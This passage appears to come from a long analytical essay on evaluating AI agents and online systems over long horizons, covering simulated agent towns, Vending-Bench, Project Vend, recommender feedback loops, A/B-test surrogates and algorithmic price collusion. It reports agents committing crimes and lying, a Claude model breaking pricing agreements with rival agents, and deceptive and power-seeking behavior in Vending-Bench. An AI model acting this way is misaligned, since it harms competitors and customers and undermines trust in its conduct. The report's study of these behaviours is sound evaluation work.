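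Emergence AI describes this as a safe agent learning unsafe norms from its peers. But an agent that was always disposed to retaliate against arson would have produced the same two records, because nobody in the Claude town committed arson. A tester could tell the two explanations apart by copying Kade's memory after day 10 and putting the copy in a peaceful town. The copy should commit crimes there if Kade's norms changed lastingly, but not if Kade was following a fixed rule about retaliation.

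### One role and one run

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) rebuilds a smaller version of the simulation from the published prompts and logs, since Emergence AI has not released the code. This version uses a different Grok model, 39 tools and runs of three simulated days, with energy falling faster to fit the shorter time. In three runs with identical rules, the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 33 and survivors from 2 to 7.

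Akkil and colleagues also ran each configuration several times. They report that the general pattern stayed the same while the numbers varied, but they give figures for only one representative run per town. Because the ten agents in a town respond to one another for 15 days, each run is a single observation, like the 100 episodes at one company in the earlier example of clustered failures. The rebuilt version suggests that the numbers could vary a great deal.

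It also shows how much one role can matter. In a later set of 26 runs, in which crime paid better, the agent with the conflict mediator's role committed 827 of 917 crimes. If something similar happened in the original Grok town, much of the difference between models could come from how literally each one took a single paragraph of instructions. In the mixed town, where Gemini ran that role, the agent committed only three crimes. Two other Gemini agents, Flora and the behavior analyst Mira, committed 216 of the 237 in the paper's breakdown by agent. (The paper does not explain why this total is lower than the 352 on the company's site.)

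Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude from the original logs that the deaths appear to have come from lack of energy rather than violence. Some agents died while they still had credits to recharge with. The violent Grok town and the peaceful GPT-5-mini town may therefore have collapsed for the same reason. The rebuilt version is weaker evidence of how violent Grok agents are, because the researchers adjusted its rules until the town behaved like the original.

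The platform's design also affects which acts count as crimes and how tempting they are. Each agent had a need for "influence", and the instructions listed punching and intimidation among the ways to satisfy it, but also described violence as criminal. The arson tool's description reserved it for agents whose character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Some agents may have taken this as an invitation to play such a character.

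### Predicting the end from the first week

Akkil and colleagues observe that the towns had diverged within the first week and suggest that early data could predict how a long run will end. As a rough check, the table uses their daily counts to give the running total of actions the classifier flagged for any kind of violation. These totals are higher than the crime counts because they include attempts, lies and mentions of earlier crimes.

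| Model | Day 1 | Day 4 | Day 7 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 19 | 23 | 23 |
| Mixed | 5 | 47 | 127 | 600 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 131 | 249 | 1,018 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 51 | 315 | 414 | 414 |

The three towns with the most flagged actions could already be clearly ranked by their counts on the first day. The other two had no flagged actions that day, although one would keep all its agents and the other would lose them all. Voting would have distinguished these two, since the Claude agents passed twelve measures on the first day and the GPT-5-mini agents never voted. But an analyst who already knows the outcome can nearly always find an indicator that fits it. The first day's counts also did not predict the lies in the Claude town, where the first flagged message came on day 10.

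Two of the five towns had died out by the end of the first week, so a forecast made then would only have described what had already happened to them. For the other three, the early data may only have shown which model was running, which an operator already knows. A useful forecast would have to distinguish between runs of the same model that end differently. Testing this takes many runs per model, all recorded from the start. Runs as varied as those of Hyland-Wood and colleagues would suit such a test.

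Emergence AI's summary gives less reason to expect early warning than the paper does. It describes tipping points at which coordination collapses all at once, perhaps too fast for monitoring and intervention to work. The customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues studied collapsed this way. Each town was run only once, which is too few runs to tell whether sudden collapse is more common than collapse with early warning.

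The study also doesn't show that short tests would have rated the four models equally, because it includes no short tests of them. The Grok agents threw the first punches on the first day, and a theft followed about 75 minutes later, which suggests that a one-day trial in the same town would have distinguished them from the Claude agents. The study compares small, cheap models from early 2026, and its firmest result is that towns with the same rules and starting conditions can end very differently. It doesn't establish whether this would also happen with models that look the same at first.

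### A vending machine business for a simulated year

The outcome of *Vending-Bench*, a test from the company Andon Labs, is easier to measure because it is an amount of money. An agent runs a simulated vending machine business, finding suppliers, negotiating by email, setting prices and restocking the machine. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an online summary of the second version, the agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and goes bankrupt after ten missed payments. The score is the bank balance after one simulated year.

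These rules make early failure hard to see. If we ignore a charge for the text an agent writes, an agent that bought and sold nothing could pay the fee for 250 days and would go bankrupt around day 260. After three months it would still have about $320. An agent that had spent $300 on sensible stock would have less cash at that point but much better prospects.

The agent exchanges 3,000 to 6,000 messages in a run but can see only about 69,000 tokens at a time, so it depends on its notes and reminders for anything older. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, who introduced the first version of the test in 2025, found that every model they tested had some runs that went wrong, even models that usually made a profit. An agent would misread a delivery date or forget an order, and sometimes it then drifted into long, irrelevant exchanges from which it rarely recovered. The failures had no clear connection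 with when the model's context window filled up, which is evidence against forgetting as the explanation for failures late in a run.

As in imitation learning, one small error can lead to others. After misreading a delivery date, an agent running a vending machine may believe that the machine is full when it is empty. Even if a test of single tasks included reading a delivery date, it would seldom include running a business after misreading one.

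Because runs vary, each model's main score in the second version is the mean of five full-year runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a page that tracks the results. Five runs are a small sample for judging the risk of bankruptcy. A model that goes bankrupt in one run out of five on average would still have a 33% chance of getting through all five without a bankruptcy. The mean can also be high when one very profitable run makes up for several failures, as with the coin gamble, so the lowest of the five balances is worth reporting too.

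In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs tested three models as competitors, each running one vending machine on the same busy street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and that they could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. This figure is not comparable with scores from the single-shop version, because each agent's sales now depended on its rivals' prices, and replacing one rival could change the score of an otherwise unchanged model.

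The balance also doesn't show how the agent earned it. The winner broke 11 pricing agreements with its rivals, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). Conduct in the simulation has not improved steadily from one Claude model to the next. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes deceptive and power-seeking behavior in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, calls Opus 4.8 a step in the right direction, and calls Claude Fable 5 a step back. Distill Intelligence, a news tracker, adds that Fable 5 underperformed as a business, so bad conduct does not always bring higher profits. An operator who upgrades the model behind a running business can't assume that the new model will behave as well as the old one.

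### Project Vend, a real shop

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's June 2025 account of the first phase covers about a month under Claude Sonnet 3.7, when the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) concludes that Claude could handle supplier research, customer requests and stock, but that mistakes and exploitable discounts compounded.

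The largest single loss came from metal cubes, which Claude bought in quantity and priced below cost. Customers also persuaded it to give them discount codes. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount makes little sense in a shop where nearly every customer is on the staff, Claude announced that it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days. A test that scored only its reply to the employee would have given it full marks. Claude failed to retain a sound lesson, whereas the agents in Liang and colleagues' experiments turned a passing remark into a lasting rule.

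The second phase went better. By then the shop had a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and additional agents in new roles. IntuitionLabs notes that these changes were made at the same time, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. Reverting one change at a time would help, but only if each trial lasted long enough. Customers who have learned that the shop gives discounts may keep asking for them after the software changes, so results from the first weeks of a new arrangement would partly reflect the old one. Arora and colleagues' blocks are meant to outlast this contamination.

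Several shops would make the comparison easier. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, each run by one or more agents (*Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). Giving a new tool to three of the machines, chosen at random, would separate its effect from whatever else changed that month, but a test on seven machines would detect only large effects.

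### Other long deployments

Andon Labs has since moved to larger businesses. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026) lists a shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and several radio stations, and reports recurring problems with lying, poor long-term planning and susceptibility to manipulation. According to Distill Intelligence, one agent, called Mona, had sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor and accepted a loss on one event in return for publicity. Sales alone don't show whether a business makes money. The loss could have been an investment or a mistake, and judging it would require comparing later sales with an estimate of what they would have been without the event.

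Real deployments can reveal problems that no one would have thought to simulate, because real customers bargain, joke and make odd requests. These deployments are good evidence that a failure can happen, but much weaker evidence of how often it happens, since there is usually only one shop, run once, and operators step in when things go wrong. Simulations can be repeated from the same starting point, but their designers decide how customers respond and how profitable crime is.

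In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira et al. (2026) gave six agents lasting memory, email accounts and unrestricted access to a command line. For two weeks, twenty researchers made requests of the agents, some friendly and some hostile. The study found ten vulnerabilities. Since some of the researchers were looking for weaknesses, the results show what determined users can bring about in two weeks rather than what would happen in an ordinary office.

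Hyland-Wood and colleagues mention a longer project by AI Digest, in which agents from several developers have worked on real-world goals for more than a year in a shared chat with internet access. Emergence AI has also completed a second study. Headlines in *Emergence coverage*, a list of press reports from September 2026, describe agents that lied, stole and developed their own dialect.

Andon Labs' radio stations may be the closest real-world counterpart to the five towns. Feedbagel's *AI Experiment Shows Vastly Different Simulated Societies* links to a report that four models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ran stations for five months. With one station per model, a difference between two stations could come from the models or from an early chance event, such as a popular show in the first week. A second station for each model would show how much two runs of the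 same model diverge.

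## Short and long experiments on recommender systems and other online platforms

Each of the simulated towns and office shops ran only once or a few times. A large online platform can instead assign millions of users at random to two versions of its software and follow both groups for months. Companies call this an *A/B test*. Users aren't reset between visits, so even a two-week test includes some carry-over, and a longer test can measure how much more appears later.

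Much of this work concerns recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, posts or products each user sees. Researchers have studied their long-run effects in simulations and in experiments on real users.

### Retraining on recommended choices

A recommender learns from users' choices, and users choose largely from what it has already recommended. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated this loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. At each step, ten new items appeared and each user picked one item they had not picked before. The paper compared four common types of recommender with a random one and an "ideal" one that knew every user's true tastes.

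In one version, the recommender trained once, after 50 steps of random recommendations, and then ran for 50 more. In the other, it trained after 10 steps and again at each of the remaining 90. To measure how alike users' choices became, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar user according to the recommender. For each pair, they divided the number of items both users had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. If two users chose 50 items each and had 10 in common, the result is 10/90, or 11%. Users with similar tastes should choose some of the same items anyway, so the researchers compared each pair's result with its result under the ideal recommender.

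When the recommender was trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference soon faded. With repeated training, the difference kept growing, without making users enjoy their choices more. Users who enjoyed their choices less than they would have under the ideal recommender tended to be those whose choices had converged most. In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation from its published description, ran 400 trials of each recommender in each version, and found a similar pattern.

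The two versions differ in more than how often they were trained. The recommender that trained once started with five times as much random data and could recommend only items from the first 50 steps. Since users never repeated an item, it may have run short of good suggestions, which could explain why the excess faded. Giving both versions the same amount of initial random data and the same catalog would isolate the effect of retraining.

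The loop also distorts tests on old data. Developers often score a new recommender by how well it predicts past choices, but users were unlikely to choose items they never saw. Chaney and colleagues point out that testing on such data favors systems that resemble the one in use when the data was collected.

### Interests that drift without limit

Real users' tastes may change in response to what they see. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models this by giving a user an interest score μ for each item. The user clicks on the item with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ), so a score of 0 gives a 50% chance of a click. The score rises by a fixed step each time the user clicks on the item and falls by the same step each time the user ignores it.

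Jiang and colleagues call the user's interests *degenerate* if they drift without bound from where they started. In the weak form, the distance from the starting point exceeds any given limit at some time. In the strong form, it also stays beyond that limit from some point on.

Suppose the step is 0.01 and the score starts at 1, which gives a 73% chance of a click. A single showing changes this chance by about 0.2 percentage points, far too little to notice in a one-session test. After 500 showings, the chance is typically about 99%.

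In simulations with 100 items, shown five at a time, every recommender except a random one soon narrowed its choices to five items. A recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's interests caused faster drift than the two learning algorithms. Adding a little noise to it sped up the drift further, because random picks uncovered items the user could become even more attached to. Adding more noise slowed the drift.

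These results depend on the assumption that exposure to a liked item makes the user like it more. A simpler version in the paper's appendix makes this clear:

next μ = (1 + k)μ + b

If b is 0 and the user's interest μ starts at 1, then after one showing μ is 1.01 when k is 0.01 and 0.99 when k is −0.01. After 500 showings, μ is about 145 in the first case and less than 0.01 in the second. The outcome depends on whether exposure makes the user keener (positive k) or more bored (negative k). For any k between −2 and 0, interest settles at a fixed level.

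The theorem on strong degeneracy assumes that high interest tends to rise and low interest tends to fall. The weak form requires only that interest always has some chance of becoming more extreme, which holds even for users who get bored. If each click lowered the score by 0.01 and each ignored showing raised it, the score would hover near 0. It would still eventually pass any limit, but reaching 1 would take more than a billion billion showings. About half the items in Jiang and colleagues' simulation have negative steps of this kind, so their statement that interest in every item goes to an extreme is wrong for those items.

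Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems*, added two kinds of randomness to the model. Noise in the user's interest did not stop the drift, but a chance of losing interest and starting afresh limited it. By their formula, if interest grows by an average of 0.005 per showing and has a 1% chance of restarting each time, its expected value stays below about 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance of a click. With a 0.1% chance of restarting, the limit is about 5, or a 99% chance of a click.

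How much the drift matters depends on how often real people lose interest, which neither paper measured. The researchers wrote the drift into the rules, as Krueger and colleagues did in their simulated news service, so only experiments on real users can show how often it occurs.

### How often longer experiments reverse the result

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), the broadest account of such experiments, reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. Their standard problem is to predict from one week of data how a change in ranking will affect the number of daily users six months later. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less.

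Participants largely agreed that effects rarely change sign between the short run and the long run. They also thought reversals are overrepresented in the published literature because they make more interesting papers.

Some of the best evidence comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 200 tests of personalization algorithms, which included 1,098 altered versions of the service. For each version, it used the first 14 days to forecast the average daily outcome over 63 days. A version counted as worth launching if its effect was positive and statistically significant. Launch decisions based on the forecast agreed with those based on the full 63 days about 95% of the time.

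The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most versions had no significant effect. Of the versions the forecast would have selected for launch, 79% passed at 63 days, and these made up 65% of all the versions that passed. Together with the 95% agreement, these figures imply that about 96 of every 1,000 versions passed. The forecast would have selected 62 of them, missed 34 and wrongly selected 17 others. A rule of never launching anything would therefore have agreed with the 63-day decision about 90% of the time.

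The overlap between the two periods also helped the forecast, since the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average it was predicting.

More reassuringly, the forecast never favored a version that proved significantly harmful at 63 days. Zhang and colleagues argue that the benefits of short tests outweigh their errors. They estimate that Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to make up for the missed improvements, and that cutting tests from two months to two weeks could quadruple the number it runs. This reasoning works when the main harm from an error is a missed improvement, but it would not justify short tests where one bad launch could do serious or lasting damage.

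Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find an experiment in which a significant effect in one direction later became significant in the other. This strict definition of a reversal excludes effects that faded to nothing and harm that was too small to detect at first.

### Experiments that did change sign

Workshop participants said reversals are more common in three areas: changes to the quality or relevance of content, pricing, and aggressive charging in games, which raises revenue until players leave. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for two cases involving quality. Sigerson and colleagues describe two more.

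| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook gave some users a feed with fewer quality controls | About 0.4% more posts viewed after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered and rose above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
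| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users came back less often |

In all four cases, the immediate response and the slower one had different causes. A misleading headline gets a click immediately, but users take longer to learn that a site wastes their time. In Facebook's first experiment, most of the early increase came from switching off the controls on clickbait and on pages built to show advertisements.

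The evidence for these cases is thin. The one-month figure for Facebook comes from a leaked internal document. The two-year result comes from a book that doesn't give the size of the decline. The YouTube figures also come from a book, in which an executive recalled them. None of these accounts gives a margin of error. They make a plausible case that quality is an exception, but they can't show how large or common the reversals are.

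If the Facebook and YouTube reversals are typical, the Netflix study would have missed some reversals like them. YouTube's result turned positive between three weeks and three months, and Facebook's reversed between one month and two years. A 63-day average includes the early weeks, so it changes sign later than the daily effect does.

A metric can also rise at first because a change confuses users. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on the home page of MSN, Microsoft's news site, that replaced a button for the Outlook.com website with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, clicks on its neighbor by 27% and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%. The increase shrank rapidly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues think that confused users were clicking repeatedly, or trying the next button to see whether it worked. Microsoft stopped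 the experiment early.

### Effects that keep growing

Even when an effect keeps its sign, its size can change enough to alter the decision. In an experiment at Pinterest, a site for saving and sharing images, a notification badge raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. The effects of advertising tend to grow instead. When the radio service Pandora varied the number of advertisements for almost two years, effects after one year could be more than double those at two months. Google found that such effects grow quickly at first and then level off, although in some of its tests on mobile phones they were still growing after many weeks.

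Workshop participants estimated that a change to a social media platform's ranking takes about a month to have half its final effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size along a simple exponential curve, it reaches only 15% of that size after one week. Detecting an effect that small takes about 45 times as many users as detecting the full effect.

In a made-up example, a website shows more advertisements. Revenue per visit rises by 3% immediately, but visits eventually fall by 4%, with half of that drop within the first 30 days.

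| Day | Visits | Revenue that day | Average revenue so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.6% | +2.4% | +2.7% |
| 14 | −1.1% | +1.9% | +2.4% |
| 63 | −3.1% | −0.2% | +1.1% |
| 180 | −3.9% | −1.1% | −0.1% |

Visits fall from the start and revenue per visit stays the same after the first day, so neither reverses. Their product, daily revenue, does reverse, dropping below its old level after about eight weeks. Cumulative revenue takes about five months to drop below what it would have been at the old daily level.

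### Predicting the long run from the short run

Since companies can't wait months for every decision, they rely on *surrogates*, short-run measurements that predict a long-run outcome. The simplest surrogate is the same outcome measured over a short period, such as using this week's viewing to predict viewing in six months. The workshop's participants found this surrogate hard to improve on.

The economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining several measurements into a *surrogate index*. An analyst uses old records to work out a formula that predicts the long-run outcome from short-run behavior, then applies it to each user in a new experiment and compares the two groups' average predictions.

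Suppose a streaming service wants to know how many subscribers will stay for six months. In its old records, 80% of people who watched on at least four days in their first two weeks stayed, and 50% of the others did. In a new experiment, a feature that starts the next episode automatically raises the share of such frequent viewers from 55% to 60%. The index predicts these retention rates:

with the feature: 0.60 × 80% + 0.40 × 50% = 68%

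without it: 0.55 × 80% + 0.45 × 50% = 66.5%

The predicted long-run effect is a gain of 1.5 percentage points. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, set out the two assumptions behind such a prediction:

- *Surrogacy* means that once the analyst knows a user's short-run behavior, knowing whether the user had the new feature adds nothing to the prediction. The short-run measurements must therefore capture everything the feature leaves behind that matters later.
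- *Comparability* means that short-run behavior predicts the long-run outcome in the new experiment just as it did in the old records. If a new rival has since reduced frequent viewers' retention to 70%, the predicted gain should be 1 point instead of 1.5.

Surrogacy fails if the feature also annoys people in a way that isn't reflected in their viewing days. Suppose it lowers retention by two points among frequent and infrequent viewers alike. Actual retention with the feature is 0.60 × 78% + 0.40 × 48% = 66%, half a point lower than without it. The feature reduces retention even though it increases viewing and frequent viewers are more likely to stay. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*.

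Comparisons based on old records can also mislead because the people being compared differ in other ways. Frequent viewers may stay because they have more free time, in which case an extra day of viewing won't make anyone else more likely to stay. Sigerson and colleagues report that researchers checked several methods based on such records against the long Pandora experiment and found that the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

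Hartog and colleagues tested both assumptions in 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. If both held and the relationships were linear, the effect of a change should follow the same trend over time as the outcome. The trends differed, and chance would produce a difference that large about two times in 100,000. They instead predict the effect on day 55 from the effects measured in the first 20 days, using the past experiments that most resemble the new one. This avoids the surrogacy assumption but requires many completed long experiments.

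Across past experiments, early and late effects can appear to be related even if none of the changes did anything. Random assignment sometimes puts more active people in one group by chance, and those people are likely to be more active on both day 7 and day 60. Sigerson and colleagues suggest checking for this by shuffling the group labels at random, which removes any true effects, and seeing whether the relationship persists. One remedy is to split each experiment's users in half and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other, so that the same chance imbalance doesn't affect both measurements.

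### Why a permanent change is harder to predict

The classical surrogate index suits a treatment that ends, such as a job training course. Most changes to a platform stay in place and go on affecting users after the test. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, distinguish two quantities:

effect of a permanent change = outcome if the change runs throughout − outcome if it never runs

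effect of a temporary change = outcome if it runs during the test and then stops − outcome if it never runs

Classical surrogate methods estimate the effect of a temporary change. In the advertising example, visits are down 1.1% after 14 days. If the extra advertisements then stopped and users returned as gradually as they had left, visits on day 180 would be down only about 0.02%, compared with 3.9% if the advertisements kept running. A forecast from these methods would therefore be far too optimistic even if the short-run data were perfectly accurate.

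Huang and colleagues' method forecasts behavior one period at a time. It uses data from the experiment to fit a rule that predicts the next period's behavior from this period's behavior and whether the change is present. It then applies the rule repeatedly to produce two forecasts, one with the change always present and one with it always absent. This relies on the Markov assumption from the theory of short tests, and on the rule continuing to hold after the test ends. Huang and colleagues tested the method on two long experiments at the Chinese social network WeChat, each with more than a million users. It reduced bias by an average of 59.8% compared with two simple forecasting methods.

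### How gaming ruins a surrogate

A surrogate can become useless when people aim for it. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where, in past experiments, activity on day 7 predicted activity on day 60. A team that wanted a good result could send users a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would jump without any change in what made earlier users stay.

The same thing can happen without any intent to cheat. Suppose product improvements and reminders each raise activity on day 7 by 1%, but by day 60 the improvements still have their full effect and the reminders have none. If 80% of past changes were improvements, an analyst finds that each 1% gain on day 7 predicts a 0.8% gain on day 60. The company then rewards teams for gains on day 7, and they turn to reminders because those are easier to build. Once only 20% of changes are improvements, a 1% gain on day 7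 predicts only a 0.2% gain on day 60, even though each kind of change has the same effect as before.

The company can discover this only by continuing to run some experiments to day 60.

### What long experiments leave out

Few long experiments exist, and companies choose them in ways that bias the evidence. Sigerson and colleagues could identify only a handful of platforms that test single features for three months or more. Teams usually end a test early if it shows a very large good or bad effect, and reserve the longest trials for their most important changes. Obviously harmful changes are therefore the least likely to have long-run results. Microsoft stopped the MSN experiment, for example, so nobody knows what the users in it would have done after six months. The agreement that reversals are rare is based mainly on changes that looked acceptable early on.

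In many long experiments, the system being tested also changes, because developers keep adding features to the new version and the recommender keeps learning from new data. If the recommender trains on data from both groups of users, each group's choices influence what the other sees, which makes the feedback loop that Chaney and colleagues simulated harder to detect. If the groups' data is kept separate, the recommender learns from different data in the test than it would after launch.

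Even a perfect comparison between users misses how people respond to the platform as a whole. Video makers have little reason to change their work when 1% of viewers get a new ranking system, but they may change it a lot when everyone gets it. Cunningham and colleagues note that the long experiments on chronological feeds measured effects on viewers but not on the people who produce the posts. The workshop considered single changes and set aside the combined effect of the many changes a platform makes over six months.

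Most of these experiments also measure business outcomes, such as visits, viewing time and revenue. These show whether people keep using a service, but people may do so out of habit and not because it does them good. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes in ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being and political polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its ranking and found no difference in general well-being between those who had the change and a group that had gone without it for six months. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, 2% fewer users reported comparing themselves unfavorably with others, but general well-being did not change measurably.

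Surveys of this size are good at ruling out large average effects. With 50,000 people in each group, a survey would usually detect a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. But an average difference that small could mean that 2% of users got worse by a full standard deviation and everyone else stayed the same. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be harmless to most viewers and harmful to someone with an eating disorder. They also describe a proposed change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the most exposed 5% of users, rather than the average across all users.

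## Economic evidence from repeated games, pricing algorithms and habits

Long platform experiments can detect slow effects, but they can't show how a system would respond to an event that hasn't happened yet, such as a betrayal by a rival. Economists study such responses with repeated games, in which the same players meet many times and can react to what happened earlier.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

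In each round of a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. In a single round, defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does.

Suppose one player always cooperates, while another cooperates until betrayed and then defects forever, a strategy called *grim trigger*. Against a partner who never defects, both play identically, however many rounds anyone watches. But over 100 rounds, a partner who always defects earns 500 points against the first player and 104 against the second.

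Whether grim trigger deters defection depends on the *discount factor* δ, the value of a point in the next round relative to a point now. Against grim trigger, the two options are worth

cooperating forever: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

defecting from now on: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. If δ is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting 14. δ can also be the chance that another round follows, in which case the game must last at least two rounds on average for cooperating to be as good as defecting. A test that ends after one round removes the reason to cooperate, so a player who knows the test is that short may defect in it but cooperate in a longer game.

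The *folk theorem* generalizes this result. If players are patient enough and can see each other's moves, they can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on them. Here that minimum is 1 point per round, so players can sustain constant cooperation or many mixtures of cooperation and defection. Constant defection is also stable. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out that this theory identifies which outcomes players can sustain, but not which one a particular learning process will reach.

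One cooperative round therefore reveals little about a player's strategy, and a million cooperative rounds may reveal no more. A tester can learn more by defecting once, in round 2, and then cooperating again:

| Player's strategy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Cooperate until betrayed | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
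| Copy the tester's last move | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Cooperate until betrayed twice | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

Four rounds with one deliberate defection separate the first three strategies. Telling the first from the last takes a second defection.

### Pricing algorithms that punish price cuts

Competing sellers face a similar dilemma, since each gains by undercutting the other but both earn more if neither does. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two simulated firms set prices by Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that Krueger and colleagues also tested. Each algorithm chose among 15 prices and remembered both firms' prices from the previous period. The algorithms had no instructions to collude and could not communicate.

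Each unit costs 1 to supply. The competitive price, at which neither firm can gain in a single period by changing its price alone, is about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92. With 100 potential customers, each firm makes a profit of 22.3 per period at the competitive price and 33.7 at the monopoly price. A firm that cuts its price to 1.66 while its rival stays at 1.92 earns 41.2 and leaves the rival with 20.1. The same calculation as in the prisoner's dilemma shows that grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price if δ is at least (41.2 − 33.7)/(41.2 − 22.3), or about 0.4, which is below the 0.95 used in the experiment.

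Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting of the algorithms and ended each session once neither algorithm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. They measured profits on a scale from 0% at the competitive level to 100% at the monopoly level. Average profits were between 70% and 90%, depending on the settings, and 85% in the main experiment.

High prices alone don't show that the algorithms had learned to punish undercutting, so the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period and let the second follow its learned strategy. When both had been charging 1.78, the second algorithm responded by cutting its own price by about 13%, whether the forced cut was large or small. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the deviating firm's discounted profits by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more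 than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both firms charged even less in the next period, which would not happen if prices were simply drifting back to their resting point.

Ordinary price records would not contain this pattern. Each strategy specifies a response to each of the 225 possible combinations of last period's prices, but once both firms charge constant prices, only one of them occurs.

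### Strategy or failed learning

Prices can also be high because an algorithm hasn't learned that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues raise this possibility about an earlier study by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak. Q-learning firms in that study restricted output even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future, so they could not have been deterring each other with threats in those conditions.

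Calvano and colleagues' own algorithms behaved differently. When they had no memory, they earned only slightly more than competitive profits. When the discount factor fell to 0.35, the profit measure dropped to 16%, and the coarse price grid alone could account for about 12 points of that. In about half of the main experiment's sessions, each algorithm's prices were a best response to the other's strategy, and the average loss from imperfect responses was only 0.2%. These results and the forced price cuts are good evidence of strategy.

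The finding doesn't extend to every learning algorithm. Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller wins all the customers. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB had reached competitive prices. Two copies of UCB kept prices near the maximum, although UCB learns only from its own profits, without using the rival's price. Punishment is unlikely to explain those prices, so a regulator who saw only high prices could confuse them with prices sustained by punishment.

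A more practical objection is that the algorithms learn slowly. With mid-range settings, Calvano and colleagues' algorithms took 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes. The algorithms began to raise prices much earlier, and a firm could train its algorithm in a simulation first. But when the researchers paired trained algorithms with new partners, the profit measure fell from 85% to about 20%, because each original pair had coordinated in its own way. Profits recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

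Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could obtain a firm's pricing algorithm and examine it in a simulated market. An authority that paired the algorithm with an unfamiliar rival might at first see fairly competitive profits, so it would need to test the algorithm with its original rival.

The simulated markets were also simple. Calvano and colleagues added complications one at a time, and most reduced collusion without ending it. The profit measure was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Letting a firm enter and leave at random weakened collusion the most. The measure fell below 60%, punishments became mild, and many price cuts became profitable.

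### Gasoline stations that adopted pricing software

Evidence from real markets avoids the problem of realism but gives researchers less control. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German gasoline stations. Algorithmic pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017, but nobody published which ones had bought it. The researchers therefore looked for abrupt changes in each station's pricing that would suggest a switch to software, and found that most of these changes came around 2017.

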